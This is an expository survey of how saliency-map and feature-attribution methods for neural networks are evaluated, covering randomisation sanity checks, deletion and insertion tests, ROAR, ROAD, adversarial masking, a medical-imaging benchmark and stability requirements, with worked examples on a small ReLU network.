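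A second study asked 25 people, about half of them from universities, to compare pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. When they saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was on offer and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date. Another 32% were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition, which makes it plausible but not necessarily faithful. Fourteen participants had met disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two used a measure of faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues combine the first two groups to report that 86% lacked a principled approach.

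*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods a goal of training, so that developers can control how much a network's explanations differ. This changes the network rather than the methods. If training makes the network closer to linear around each input, the methods should be expected to give similar results, but similar results alone would not show that the network had become closer to linear.

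*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a reader who receives only the scores from one local explanation can conclude nothing definite about a complex network, unless the developer also vouches that the network is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. It also argues that such explanations in their current form would probably not be appropriate under the European Union's AI Act. Someone who can run the network can check the explanation further. LIME's software, for example, can report its linear model's error on the samples along with the scores. For the small network, the equally weighted fit misses each of the four outputs by 0.25.

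## Whether a map depends on what the network learned

If a trained network and one with random weights give the same map, the map can't be showing what the trained network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

### Scrambling the weights and the labels

In the first test, the researchers replace the weights of a trained network's output layer with random numbers and compute a new map. They then randomise the next layer down as well, and so on until no learned weights are left. At each stage they measure how similar the new map is to the original. If a method's maps depend on the learned weights, they should become less similar to the original as more layers are randomised.

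For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network on them. The shuffled labels had no connection with the pictures, so the network could only memorise them. They trained it until it got more than 95% of the training set right, and it did no better than chance on new pictures. A map that explains how pictures relate to labels should differ between this network and one trained on the true labels.

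They ran the weight test on Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages. They also ran both tests on a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. To compare maps, they used the Spearman rank correlation between the pixels' scores, once with signed scores and once with absolute values. For ImageNet, they added two measures of visual similarity. SSIM (structural similarity) compares the maps in small windows, and the other compares the directions of their edges. Comparing gradient maps with random noise gave values very close to zero on all these measures.

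| Method | Result when the weights are randomised from the top down |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM | The map changes substantially |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The signed order of the pixels changes almost at once, but the outline of the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map barely changes when the upper layers are randomised |

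In one example, an Inception v4 network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its guided backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from the map for the same network with completely random weights.

The methods in the middle row keep the outline because they multiply by the input. The background of an MNIST digit is zero, so the map always has the shape of the digit, even for the network that memorised shuffled labels. Only the signs and sizes of the scores within the digit carry information about the network, and a viewer can easily overlook them.

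In the small network, changing the output weights can leave the displayed guided backpropagation map unchanged. Replacing the weights 1, −1 and 2 with 0.5, −1.5 and 1 changes the output at (2, 1) from 2 to 0 and the gradient from (0, 2) to (−1, 2). The guided backpropagation scores change from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), but the two maps are identical once the software scales both to full brightness. The scaled map is the same for any output weights as long as the first is positive and the second negative, because the guided rule then still blocks h2.

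### Maps that redraw the picture

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no network or training, so it would fail both tests completely. Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to the maps from some saliency methods. They warn that people who see a bird's outline in a map may take it as confirmation that the network recognised the bird.

A convolutional network can produce a saliency map that shows edges without any training. Suppose a row of six pixels has the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the network adds up ReLU(right pixel − left pixel) over all neighbouring pairs. Only the unit that spans the step from 0 to 1 is on. The gradient is therefore −1 for the last dark pixel, 1 for the first bright pixel and 0 for the rest, so the map marks the edge. In a network with one convolutional layer, a pixel's gradient depends only on the filter and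 on which nearby units are on. In a uniform area the same units are on around every pixel, so all the pixels get the same score and only the edges stand out. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they don't prove it.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) give a more specific explanation for guided backpropagation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They prove that, in a network with one layer of random filters, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the input picture if there are enough filters, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

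In the proof, a filter's ReLU is active only when the filter has a positive dot product with the patch of the picture it covers, so the active filters point, on average, in the direction of that patch. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals, so it adds these filters with positive coefficients, and the sum approaches the patch. Doing this for every patch rebuilds the picture. The plain gradient adds the same filters with a random mixture of positive and negative coefficients, which gives noise. If the small network had thousands of random hidden units instead of three, guided backpropagation at (2, 1) would give scores in a ratio of about 2 to 1, the same as the input.

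The number of filters needed for this grows with p/ε², where p is the number of values each filter covers and ε is the error in the rebuilt picture. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, p is 27, and Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters are needed to keep the error to 0.1. The small filters of convolutional networks therefore make the effect much easier to produce.

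The DeconvNet ignores whether a unit was on, so in this simple network it produces noise. With max-pooling added, it too reconstructs the image, though imperfectly, because the recorded positions of the maxima mostly reveal which units were on. This imperfect reconstruction might explain the texture-like patterns in its maps.

The proof extends to deeper random networks but doesn't apply directly to trained weights. However, Nie and colleagues tested a trained VGG-16 on a photograph of a tabby cat and found that both methods gave almost the same map for randomly chosen classes as for the predicted one, while the plain gradient's map changed greatly.

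### Backward rules that forget the later layers

Other methods lose information about the class in a different way. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) studies methods whose backward pass uses modified rules instead of the gradient. One of them, LRP-α1β0, is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries.

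Repeating this step makes different starting points look alike. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two-thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one-third to the other. Relevance that starts as (1, 0) becomes (0.67, 0.33), then (0.56, 0.44), then (0.52, 0.48). Starting from (0, 1) gives (0.48, 0.52) after three layers. If the two starting points represent two classes, their maps are almost the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such tables converges to a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting point into a multiple of the same map. The later layers can then change only the map's overall scale and sign, even though the last layer decides the class.

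They tested a small network on CIFAR-10 and two large ones, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on ImageNet, using 200 images. For VGG-16, the LRP-α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical on the same photograph. Across the affected methods, the maps for the correct class and a random class had a structural similarity (SSIM) very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. They also replaced the relevance at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors and passed both back through the network. For most of the modified rules, the two results had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

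The affected methods include guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and PatternAttribution. The basic LRP rule isn't affected, because in a ReLU network it is equivalent to gradient times input. DeepLIFT isn't affected either, because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT also converged, which is good evidence that they had identified the cause.

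Sixt and colleagues also corrected the 2018 results. A bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when the early layers were randomised. But Sixt and colleagues' own guided backpropagation maps also stayed the same when only the last layer was randomised, so the bug doesn't explain the method's insensitivity to the later layers.

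*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps differently, as showing the input information used in the decision rather than scores for the inputs. This interpretation makes a stable map less surprising, but the map would still mislead someone who reads it as a ranking of features.

### Whether the choice of task decides the result

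An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit. The units of a random network may respond to the digit too, so the two maps could be similar even if the method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the 2018 tests are confounded in this way, because the task determines both what the network learns and which pictures researchers test it on. They propose comparing trained and random networks on several tasks, including artificial ones where the two networks should respond to different things.

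For one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the altered pictures. For another, they added a rectangle or a circle to digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. They also paired small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one photograph determined the label. A ResNet18 fine-tuned on the pairs was about 77% accurate. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network and for the same network before fine-tuning. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods pass the revised test.

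These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation maps never depend on the trained network. They are consistent with the findings of Sixt and colleagues, because training on a new task can change the early layers, which guided backpropagation responds to. The evidence is mostly example maps that readers have to compare by eye. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between the existing methods.

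Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* that the conclusions for images don't carry over directly to text.

### Noise and unchanged networks

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a contradiction. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on the weight test. But when the researchers blurred the regions that each method scored highest, these methods predicted the effect on the output much better than gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients did. (Several of the researchers helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the question.)

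Part of their explanation is that noisy maps do well on the test. SSIM is close to zero whenever the scores in two maps are unrelated, so a program that ignored the network and drew random dots would get an almost perfect result. In the 2018 calibration, two maps of pure noise had an SSIM of about 0.0002. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so a low similarity between gradient maps may partly reflect this resemblance rather than sensitivity to the weights.

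They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same, because randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact at first. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, and the lake should stay dark on the map. Strong activations also tend to remain influential when the weights above them are random. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the less active group has the larger positive effect on a unit in the layer above no more than about 3% of the time.

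Randomising a layer barely changes the output of some networks. ResNets, for example, have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores were still strongly correlated with the old ones, and the LRP map hardly changed. The map should stay much the same in that case, so a method that gave a very different one would be less faithful.

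This argument explains moderate similarity between maps better than near-identity. A map for "Persian cat" that almost matches the map for "spaniel" is suspicious even though the lower layers are the same, because the two class scores should depend on different parts of the photograph. Binder and colleagues accept that randomising the weights should affect the explanation, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. They recommend the test only for deciding whether there is any effect.

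Comparing absolute values can also hide the effect of randomising the weights. If a score changes from 2 to −2, its absolute value stays the same. Binder and colleagues cite work by Sundararajan and Taly in which integrated gradients failed the randomisation test with absolute values but passed with signed scores.

Recent results show that the outcome of a randomisation test can depend heavily on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared SplitLRP maps. The rank correlation was about 1.00 and the edge measure about 0.99, but SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports the reverse error, in which a map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation although the order of its regions had changed completely. The overlap between the top 10% of regions was 0.109, about what chance would give.

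### Two attempts to repair the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the advantage for noisy methods. Their smoothed test averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing it, and randomises the layers from the bottom up. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, gradient methods scored worse under this test, while guided backpropagation's score barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise that averaging can remove therefore accounts for only a small part of the difference.

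Their other test does without a similarity measure. It computes

(complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

where "after" refers to the map for a fully randomised network. Complexity is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, −Σ p·log(p), where p is the share of pixels in each bin. If a map's scores are split equally between two bins and randomisation spreads them equally over eight, the entropy rises from 0.69 to 2.08 and the result is 2. A positive result counts in the method's favour, on the assumption that a random network should have a less orderly explanation.

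Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. Guided backpropagation now ranked above gradients and SmoothGrad, and no method was best in every setting. Random maps, included as a control, generally scored lower than they had on the original test, but LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below them in some settings.

They also measured the tests' reliability by checking whether results stayed stable under tiny changes to the input or network and shifted under large ones. The complexity test scored best in nine of the 16 settings, the smoothed test in the other seven, and the original test in none. Many of the differences were small, and all the scores lay between about 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

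The assumption behind the complexity test fails for some methods. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that LIME and Kernel SHAP give completely flat maps for a fully randomised ResNet-50, because the network's output no longer depends on the superpixels. A flat map has an entropy of zero, so the complexity test would give both methods −1, its lowest possible score, for correctly showing that no region matters.

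### What a pass and a fail establish

Hedström and colleagues point out that the maps from every method they tested, including guided backpropagation, changed to some extent, so all the methods pass a test of whether the weights have any effect at all. It is more useful to ask which weights matter. Guided backpropagation responds to the early layers, which detect edges and textures, but hardly at all to the later layers, which turn these into a decision. It therefore can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

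Before counting an unchanged map as a failure, a tester needs to check that randomising the weights changed the output being explained. If it did not, as in the ResNet-34 example, an unchanged map may be correct. A method that fails the test can still be useful for some purposes. Sixt and colleagues note that simple local features in brain scans may be enough to predict Alzheimer's disease, and a map that ignores the later layers could still show where those features are. The user would need some other reason to believe that the network relies on them.

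Passing these tests is less informative than failing them, because a method can pass and still mislead. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, and *GeoXplain* (2026), which applies the weight test to a weather-forecasting network, says the same about using them to establish scientific validity. For example, a method that reverses the sign of every score in a gradient map responds to the weights exactly as strongly as the gradient does. At (1, 2) in the small network, it would give (1, −3) instead of (−1, 3) and mislead the reader about the effect of both features.

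## Whether removing the highlighted features changes the output

A gradient map with every sign reversed passes the randomisation tests, but removing a feature or two reveals the error. At (1, 2) in the small network, the output is 5 and the gradient is (−1, 3). The gradient ranks x2 highest, and setting x2 to zero lowers the output to 0. The reversed map, (1, −3), ranks x1 highest, but setting x1 to zero raises the output to 6. Deletion tests apply this check to whole rankings of features, usually over thousands of images.

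### Deletion, insertion and infidelity

A deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the features by their scores.
2. Replace the highest-scored features with a fixed value, such as zero or the average colour, and run the network again.
3. Continue down the ranking, a few per cent of the features at a time, and record the class probability or the accuracy at each stage.
4. Plot these values against the share of features removed and compute the area under the curve.

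A small area under the curve suggests a good map, because it means the output fell early. In the small network at (1, 2), removing features in the gradient's order gives outputs of 5, 0 and 0, and the area is 1.25 if straight lines join the points. Reversing the order gives 5, 6 and 0, with an area of 4.25. Some researchers also remove the lowest-scored features first and check that the output stays high for as long as possible.

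An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-scored features first, so a larger area under the output curve is better. Restoring features in the gradient's order gives outputs of 0, 6 and 5, with an area of 4.25, while the reversed map gives 0, 0 and 5, with an area of 1.25. Petsiuk and colleagues popularised the insertion and deletion curves with their work on RISE.

These tests use only the order of the scores. The gradient (−1, 3) and gradient times input (−1, 6) get identical results. Infidelity, a measure from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, also tests the size of the scores:

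infidelity = average over e of [e·g − (f(x) − f(x − e))]²

Here e is a random change to the input, g is the list of scores, and e·g is the sum of each feature's change times its score. The measure is low if the scores accurately predict how much the output falls when e is subtracted. For e = (0.1, 0.1), the gradient predicts a fall of 0.2, which is exactly right. Doubling both scores would not change their ranking, but the predicted fall would be 0.4, giving a squared error of 0.04. For e = (0, 2), which removes x2, the gradient predicts a fall of 6 and the output falls by 5, so the squared error is 1.

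The choice of e therefore determines which scores get low infidelity. If e is Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad with the same amount of noise gives the lowest possible infidelity, so a benchmark that uses Gaussian noise favors SmoothGrad by construction.

### Damage or lost evidence

The result of a deletion test also depends on the replacement value. If the tester replaces features with 2 instead of 0, deleting them in the gradient's order gives the outputs 5, 5 and 4, and deleting them in the reversed map's order gives 5, 4 and 4. The reversed map now scores better because the area under its output curve is smaller.

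A photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail on it even if the remaining pixels contain plenty of evidence. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new ResNet-50 trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, which shows that most of the class information had survived and the original network couldn't use it.

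The output can therefore fall because removing features damages the input, and different ways of removing them can favour different saliency methods. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) report that Tomsett and colleagues (2020) compared several tests that leave the network unchanged and found very little agreement between them. A method could do well when the most important pixels were removed first and badly when the least important ones were.

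### Retraining after removal: ROAR

Hooker and colleagues' solution, ROAR (remove and retrain), is to remove the highest-scored pixels from every picture in the training and test sets and train a new network on the result. The new network has been trained on pictures with missing pixels, so if its accuracy is low, the missing pixels must have contained information that wasn't available in the rest of the picture. They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting, on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs. As controls, they used a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which depends on the network.

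Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking on every dataset and at every level of removal. They were no better than the edge detector. Averaging over noisy copies with SmoothGrad didn't help, and for gradients and integrated gradients it made the results worse. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. The first squares the scores before averaging them, and the second takes their variance across the noisy copies. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, whereas the other methods removed pixels scattered over the picture, but didn't know why that helped.

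The test did not include Grad-CAM. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found Grad-CAM among the best methods, while integrated gradients again did poorly.

The main objection to ROAR is that it evaluates a different network from the one that produced the maps. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A correct map highlights the first pixel, but removing it doesn't lower the new network's accuracy, because that network can learn to use the second. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network changes and that features can be redundant. They argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the missing pixels were informative, and that testing several levels of removal should reveal when the last redundant copy disappears.

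Hooker and colleagues made artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried information about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, which removes the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as though the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone. They conclude that retraining gives the right answer. But all 16 features also shared a common source of noise, and a model fitted to such data will normally use the uninformative features to subtract that noise. If the original model did this, its accuracy fell because it had lost features it relied on. ROAR correctly found that the data contained the same information without those features, but this doesn't show whether the original model used them.

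*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the poor performance to negative scores. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so if three features have scores of 3, 0 and −2, it removes the irrelevant one before the one with −2. Features with strongly negative scores often matter to the task, so the retrained network can still learn the class from them. When Cai and colleagues ranked integrated gradients scores by absolute size, accuracy after retraining was 6% lower than with random removal, as it should be for a good ranking. Hooker and colleagues' results partly support this explanation, since squaring the scores, without any averaging, made all three basic methods slightly better than random. But negative scores don't explain the much larger gains from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

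Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scored features and remove the rest. With 10% of the features left, integrated gradients ranked first on three small image datasets, although it had done worse than random under ROAR on the same data. They take this ranking as support for the new test, because they expected integrated gradients to win on theoretical grounds. That reasoning is circular if the test is meant to check the theory. They also filled in missing features with the baseline that integrated gradients uses, which helps that method. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top features, and found that this hardly separated the methods.

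### Masks that give away the class: ROAD

Rong and colleagues found another leak in ROAR. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, a good map highlights the object, and the test replaces it with a grey patch. The new network can still work out the answer from the patch's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good map scores badly.

A network trained on the masks alone, without any pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with masks from integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad, compared with 85% for a network given the complete pictures. A small network trained to detect which pixels had been replaced made almost no mistakes when the fill colour was fixed.

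The ROAD (remove and debias) test makes the replaced pixels harder to spot. It fills each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each of the four diagonal ones has a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel gets 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5 before noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

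Rong and colleagues compared eight methods, all based on integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, using the rank correlation between the results of different tests:

| Tests compared | Fixed colour | Neighbour average with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
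| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the fixed colour, the two removal orders produced unrelated rankings. Of the four integrated gradients variants, the one with SmoothGrad was the worst when the most important pixels were removed first and the best when the least important were removed first. With the new fill, it was the best of the four in both orders. Retraining now made little difference, so ROAD skips it, which cuts the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

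Tests can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD. One likely source is the way removed pixels are filled in. On CIFAR-10, the brightness of adjacent pixels has a correlation of 0.89, so averaging nearby pixels can restore scattered pixels almost perfectly but can't restore the middle of a large hole. The test would then remove more information for a method that highlights compact regions than for one that highlights scattered pixels, even if both had found equally important features.

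### Adversarial replacement

Adversarial Information Masking (*AIM*; Hsieh, Fang and Wei, preprint, May 2026) replaces features with values from an attack on the network. The attack alters a copy of the input by moving every feature in small steps in the direction that increases the network's error, up to a fixed limit. This limit is just large enough for the complete altered copy to reduce accuracy to about chance. The test then copies the altered values into the original input, starting with either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored features.

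They compared this with zeros and with an extended version of ROAD's interpolation, using three convolutional networks on three image datasets. They measured the accuracy lost as up to half of each picture was replaced, with the most important regions first, as a share of the loss from replacing everything:

| Replacement | Grad-CAM | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.762 | 0.763 |
| Interpolation | 0.800 | 0.535 |
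| Adversarial values | 0.724 | 0.527 |

When the removed pixels are replaced with zeros, removing them in Grad-CAM's order gives about the same result as removing them in a random order, because almost any set of black patches ruins the prediction. With the other two replacements, the results for the two orders are clearly different.

Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether the two removal orders ranked the methods alike. Across 48 combinations of network, data and type of feature, including audio and brain recordings, AIM gave the most consistent rankings in 30, interpolation in 10 and zeros in 8. On ImageNet, however, interpolation was more consistent than AIM for all three networks, with correlations of about 0.76 to 0.82 against 0.49 to 0.61. They also tested whether a random ranking gives the same curve in both orders, as it should. This check is weak because the reverse of a random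 order is also random, so the difference should average zero whatever the replacement.

AIM also changes what the test measures. If each feature of the small network's input (1, 2) can move by at most 0.25, the attack lowers the output by raising x1 to 1.25 and lowering x2 to 1.75. Copying in the new x1 lowers the output by 0.25, and copying in the new x2 lowers it by 0.75. These falls are the absolute gradients, 1 and 3, multiplied by 0.25. Replacing x1 therefore lowers the output under AIM, whereas setting it to zero raised the output. The test should therefore favour methods that measure sensitivity and ignore its sign. Under AIM, an unsigned, gradient-based method was rated the most faithful in four of the five audio and brain-recording settings. With zeros, this happened in only one of the five, and integrated gradients or its absolute value won in three.

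### Black patches in breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how much the replacement value matters for a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The network is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information from them through attention. They could therefore drop a patch from the computation without putting anything in its place, which they call attention masking. They compared this with filling the patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan.

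The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout, a method for transformers, combines attention weights with gradients.

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

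With black patches, all six class-specific methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, hardly different from random. The black value lay far outside the range of values in the scans, so a few patches were enough to disrupt the network. Poolpol and colleagues say the methods perform similarly to random under fixed replacement in general, but their figures support this only for black. With white or the darkest value, the two methods in the table clearly beat the random order. They were also the best two under every replacement, though their order changed.

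A deletion score means little without a random control. For example, Grad-CAM's area is almost the same with black patches (0.347) as with attention masking (0.336), but only the attention-masking result is much better than chance.

Grad-CAM did well partly because it makes a separate map for each class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over the three classes, the area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random baseline of 0.512. Methods that use attention alone give the same map for every class, so comparing them directly with Grad-CAM is unfair. The study is also small, with 116 test scans, and its network was right only 57% of the time. Deletion tests can still assess explanations of a mediocre network, but the ranking of methods may not hold for a better one.

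### Eleven methods on three networks

In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a 2026 workshop paper at the computer vision conference CVPR, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 methods on ImageNet and ten sets of small medical images. They used ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP, which has the same kind of transformer but learned by matching pictures to captions. Their six measures included deletion, insertion, infidelity and sensitivity to small changes in the input. Averaged over all the data, SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. SmoothGrad ranked last on ViT-Base.

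The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* gives the separate scores. These are some of the results for ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet pictures:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.038 | 0.279 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.055 | 0.320 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.058 | 0.501 |
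| Integrated gradients in random directions | 0.082 | 0.149 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.083 | 0.564 |
| Plain gradient | 0.086 | 0.187 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.165 | 0.630 |

The path in guided integrated gradients depends on the size of the gradients. The control is the version with random directions. Grad-CAM has the best insertion score of all 11 methods but the worst deletion score, twice that of the control. On CLIP, its insertion score is the second best, and its deletion score is again the worst, at more than twice the control's.

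The shapes of the maps could explain the contradiction. Small scattered changes can disrupt an image network's output, as Petsiuk and colleagues warned when they designed their masks, so deleting the pixels highlighted by a speckled map lowers the output quickly. Deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order removes one solid region and leaves the rest of the picture intact. An insertion test using Grad-CAM restores that region as a recognisable piece of the object, whereas one using a speckled map restores isolated dots. If this is right, deletion tests favour speckled maps and insertion tests favour compact ones, whether or not the maps are faithful.

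The benchmark's overall ranks call for caution. Two of the six measures have identical values in every row of the supplement, though one is based on the network's confidence and the other on whether its answer is correct, so the average may count one measure twice. The paper and the supplement also give different average ranks. For Grad-CAM with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the rank is 2.67 in the paper and 4.50 in the supplement.

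We can learn little about the methods from the infidelity results. On ResNet-50 they range from 0.075 to 0.090, with standard deviations of about 0.18. Kowsar and colleagues rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before computing infidelity, although infidelity depends on the scores' size and sign. In the small network, rescaling turns both the gradient (−1, 3) and gradient times input (−1, 6) into (0, 1), which no longer shows that x1 lowers the output.

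### Results that hold across tests

The evidence from photographs favors Grad-CAM fairly consistently. It was among the best methods under ROAR on CIFAR-10 and had the highest insertion scores on ResNet-50 and ViT-Base. Hsieh and colleagues measured the gap between removing the least and the most important regions first, and Grad-CAM and its relatives had the largest gaps with all three replacements for the removed regions. The exception is the ordinary deletion test with a fixed fill, which has the best-documented faults of these tests. Grad-CAM doesn't do as well on all medical images. On ResNet-50, it came last for CT scans.

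Plain gradients did poorly on photographs in nearly every comparison. They did worse than a random order under ROAR and ranked near the bottom on ImageNet for ResNet-50 and ViT-Base. Cai and colleagues retrained only the final layer in their test, and plain gradients came last on both of its ImageNet networks. But on the medical images in the workshop benchmark, plain gradients often did well with ResNet-50 and tied for first on CT scans.

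Combining integrated gradients with SmoothGrad gave good results in several of the newer tests. It came first in Cai and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, on both a convolutional network and a transformer, and did well on both deletion and insertion on ResNet-50. Hooker and colleagues had found the same combination worse than random. The leak that Rong and colleagues discovered may explain that result, because this method's masks alone revealed the class almost 80% of the time.

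None of these studies could check its rankings against the features the networks actually used. Researchers can do that only when they plant the cue themselves.

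## Stability under small input changes, and the Nielsen tutorial

If a network gives two nearly identical photographs nearly the same class scores, their saliency maps should presumably be similar too. Nielsen and colleagues build their tutorial *Robust Explainability* around this idea. They argue that a small change to the input, whether it is noise or malicious, shouldn't alter the map much if the decision stays the same. But the map should change substantially under an adversarial attack, a deliberate, barely visible alteration that changes the network's decision. The tutorial covers gradient-based methods for image classifiers, mostly convolutional networks.

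Even a correct gradient can violate the first half of this demand. In the small network, the input (1.03, 1) has an output of 2 and a gradient of (0, 2). At (0.97, 0.99) the output is still 2, but the gradient is (−1, 3), because the input has crossed the line x1 = x2. Sarpong and Commey state the demand formally as Lipschitz stability, which requires a fixed number L such that two maps never differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs. These two inputs are about 0.06 apart and their maps differ by 1.41, so L would have to be at least 23. Pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the line can be arbitrarily close together, so no fixed L is large enough for all of them.

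### Five requirements and a table

Nielsen and colleagues list five requirements for an attribution method. Two are implementation invariance and input invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues and Kindermans and colleagues also demand. The other three are:

- **Fidelity**: removing highly scored features greatly reduces the network's performance.
- **Saturation**: the method can still give credit to a feature after its effect has levelled off.
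- **Sensitivity**: this combines the completeness and sensitivity axioms described earlier, and adds that a feature with no effect gets a score of zero.

They then give a table of which methods meet which requirements. Several of its entries conflict with these definitions, as the familiar example of saturation shows, which the tutorial also uses:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

With a baseline of 0, a method that meets the last two requirements should give x a score of 1 at x = 2.

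| Method | Score of x at 2 | Handles saturation, according to the tutorial | Has sensitivity, according to the tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | No | Yes |
| Gradient times input | 0 | No | Yes |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | Yes | No |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | No | Yes |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | 1 | Yes | Not tested |

The first three methods fail sensitivity and integrated gradients handles saturation, so the scores contradict the tutorial on both points. The tutorial itself suggests using a baseline to deal with saturation, and describes integrated gradients as designed to satisfy sensitivity. Guided backpropagation doesn't handle saturation here. It gives x a score of zero for every input, even where the output is rising, because the signal that reaches the ReLU is −1 and the method discards negative signals.

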